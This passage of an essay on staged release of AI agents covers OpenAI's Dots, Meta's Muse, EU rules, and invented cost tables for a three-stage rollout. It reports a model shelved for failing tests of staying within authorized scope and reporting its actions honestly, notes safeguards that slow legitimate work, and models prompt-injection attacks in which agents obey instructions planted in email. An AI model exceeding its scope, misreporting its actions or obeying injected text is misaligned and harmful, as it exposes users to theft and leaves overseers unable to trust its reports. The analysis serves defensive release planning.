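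Two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model in August, about eleven weeks before OpenAI did. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI therefore spent the last stage withholding a model that determined people could already get. OpenAI also couldn't reverse any stage, because people had downloaded the parameters.

### Dots and Muse

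OpenAI launched Dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers, on September 29, 2026. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI limited the launch to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans and excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. For large organizations on the Enterprise plan, Dots were a test feature that was off by default.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing Dots on the $20 Plus plan by November 20. On December 2, 64 days after the launch, OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide and credited efficiency gains for the expansion. Ortiz attributes the later start in Europe to regulatory approvals.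 OpenAI may well have checked security between stages too, but the reasons it gave for the timing were computing power, learning how people use Dots, and regulation.

OpenAI did stage some permissions. When Pro users in the US began texting their Dots in October, each Dot could exchange texts only with its owner. Users must approve purchases, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a Dot acts. At launch, Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which customers had been using for weeks, so OpenAI didn't introduce a new model and a new kind of agent on the same day.

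The December expansion changed more things at once. Plus subscribers in the US got Dots and could approve purchases through them, and Dots could now sign in to websites with a password manager. If successful attacks rise in December, OpenAI will have to work out whether more users, more abilities or both caused the rise. The next change could matter more. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. If strangers can write to those addresses, anyone who guesses one can send the agent instructions.

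Meta's rival agent, Muse, grew much faster. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). At a steady pace, that is about 220,000 new accounts a day. If their owners used them, Muse would have passed the hypothetical pilot's 30,000 user-days on its first day.

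An account isn't necessarily an active agent, and the total doesn't show how many agents attackers have reached. Muse is free, and Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That plan gives Meta a strong reason to allow purchases early, since limiting them could reduce its revenue.

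### The release that OpenAI canceled

On September 28, the day before it launched Dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and one of whether it reported its actions honestly. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

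Both evaluations test for misbehavior without an attacker, so the case shows little about resistance to prompt injection. But it does show that a release condition can work, because OpenAI dropped the release when the model failed, even though the date was close. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 50 days later. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it arrived in ChatGPT's work mode, Codex and the developer interface at the same time. OpenAI published its system card the same day.

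Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI chose the tests, graded them and set the thresholds for failure. If the model had passed narrowly, outsiders would have had little chance to object before the release. Publishing the thresholds in advance would remove some of the company's discretion without putting a government in charge of each release.

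### What the rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce the most serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The Act doesn't require companies to release agents in stages.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* for these developers, published in July 2025, is more specific. Its examples of safety measures include limiting a model to vetted users and widening access gradually on the basis of monitoring. It also sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

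| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, although the Act's own duties still apply to it.

If a hijacked agent leaks one person's emails, the leak may not count as a serious incident under the Act. It could still be a data breach under the EU's privacy law, which generally gives the responsible organization 72 hours to notify the regulator. All these deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report.

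OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. For a model as capable at hacking as Astra, those safeguards must be in place during development as well as before release. The GPT-6.2 system card lists the tracked categories as biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Ordinary theft from users through prompt injection isn't a separate category, so an agent could have a serious injection problem without crossing the threshold in any tracked category.

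Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most cyber-capable configurations for vetted users. Companies have therefore gone further than the law requires in staging access to hacking ability. Users who connect an agent to their email depend mostly on each company's decisions for protection.

### What waiting costs

Delaying a release also deprives users of its benefits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is worth 50 cents a day to each of 10 million users, and each successful attack costs $500. Payments account for 10% of the benefit and 80% of the losses. The table compares a 30-day delay for the whole agent with one for payments alone, using the two attack rates from the pilot calculation.

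| What the developer delays | Benefit lost | Losses avoided at 1,000 attacks a day | Losses avoided at 20,000 attacks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole agent | $150 million | $15 million | $300 million |
| Payments only | $15 million | $12 million | $240 million |

Delaying everything is worthwhile at the higher attack rate but a large mistake at the lower one. Delaying only payments loses slightly more than it saves at the lower rate and does better than the full delay at the higher one. A developer that doesn't know the attack rate should therefore prefer to hold back the few abilities that cause most of the harm. This assumes the developer uses the 30 days to fix the problem, since otherwise the same attacks would happen a month later.

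Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes slow, pause or stop such work, including defensive security and tasks with no obvious connection to security. It expected the safeguards to interfere more at launch than it wanted in the long run.

Competition adds to the drawbacks of waiting. Muse was already spreading when OpenAI launched Dots, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats the December expansion as a move in that contest. A cautious release doesn't protect users if it leads them to switch to a less secure rival. However, the size of this effect is unknown, and every company can simultaneously argue that its competitors won't wait.

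Developers of open-weight models lose most of their choices about staging after release. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that access controls fail once models are widely available. Anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards, and the developer has no effective way to update them. A developer can still test the model with trusted partners or offer it on its own servers for a few months first, but it cannot withdraw the parameters once they are published, so the conditions for publishing them should be stricter than for releasing a hosted agent.

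Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need their own hacking agents. They would confine these agents to audited practice networks and use the findings to build agents that can only defend. This plan also depends on restricted access, so their argument isn't a reason to drop restrictions.

### One agent, three stages

Consider an invented office agent that reads email, sends messages and makes payments.

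| Stage | Length | Users | What it reads | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 days | 1,000 | Messages from known contacts | Every action |
| Two | 60 days | 100,000 | All email and the web | Payments |
| Three | Open-ended | 10 million | All email and the web | None |

Once attackers take an interest, one user-day in 1,000 includes a malicious instruction, and the agent follows 2% of these instructions. Staff notice half of the successful attacks and need seven days to produce a fix. The fix cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.5%.

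Under the fast-attack assumption, criminals start three days after the agent begins reading strangers' messages. In stage two, the agents then read about 100 malicious instructions a day and obey two, of which staff notice one. Staff learn of the problem after about a day, and roughly 16 attacks succeed before the fix. When stage three opens, the agents read 10,000 malicious instructions a day and obey 50. If the developer had released the agent to everyone at once, 200 attacks a day would have succeeded, or 1,400 in the week before the fix.

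Under the slow-attack assumption, criminals ignore the agent until it has 10 million users and then take another 60 days to start attacking. No attacks occur in stages one and two, so a developer who relies on real attacks for warning sees no reason to wait. Attacks begin on day 60 of stage three, at 200 a day.

The table gives the number of successful attacks in the first week that criminals attack the agent's 10 million users.

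| Release plan | Fast attackers | Slow attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Three stages, relying on real attacks | 350 | 1,400 |
| Three stages, with paid and planted attacks in stage two | 350 | 350 |

Stages help against slow attackers only if test attacks find the weakness that criminals later use. If the testers miss it, the bottom right figure goes back to 1,400.

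The order of the stages also matters. Stage three adds 9.9 million users and removes payment confirmation on the same day. Suppose a successful attack costs $500 if the agent can pay by itself and $100 if it can't. The slow attackers' first week then costs $700,000 when the developer has relied on real attacks. If the developer had opened the agent to 10 million users but kept confirmation for another 90 days, the attack would have arrived on day 60 and cost $140,000, and the developer would have released the fix before payments became automatic. If users approved half of the malicious payments without looking, that week would have cost $420,000 instead of $140,000.

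For attacks on users, it makes sense to widen the audience first and the permissions later. Slow attackers come only when an agent has many users, and it is better to encounter them while the agent can do little. Developers still learn from real attacks, which is much of what supporters of early exposure want, but restricting permissions limits the harm each attack can do.

The order should be reversed for misuse. If the office agent could also write exploits, one of its first 1,000 customers might use it to attack hundreds of companies, and asking the user to confirm each action wouldn't help because the user would be the attacker. The developer should give that ability to vetted defenders in stage one and withhold it from everyone else until the defenders have had time to patch, even if the rest of the agent has long been available to 10 million people.
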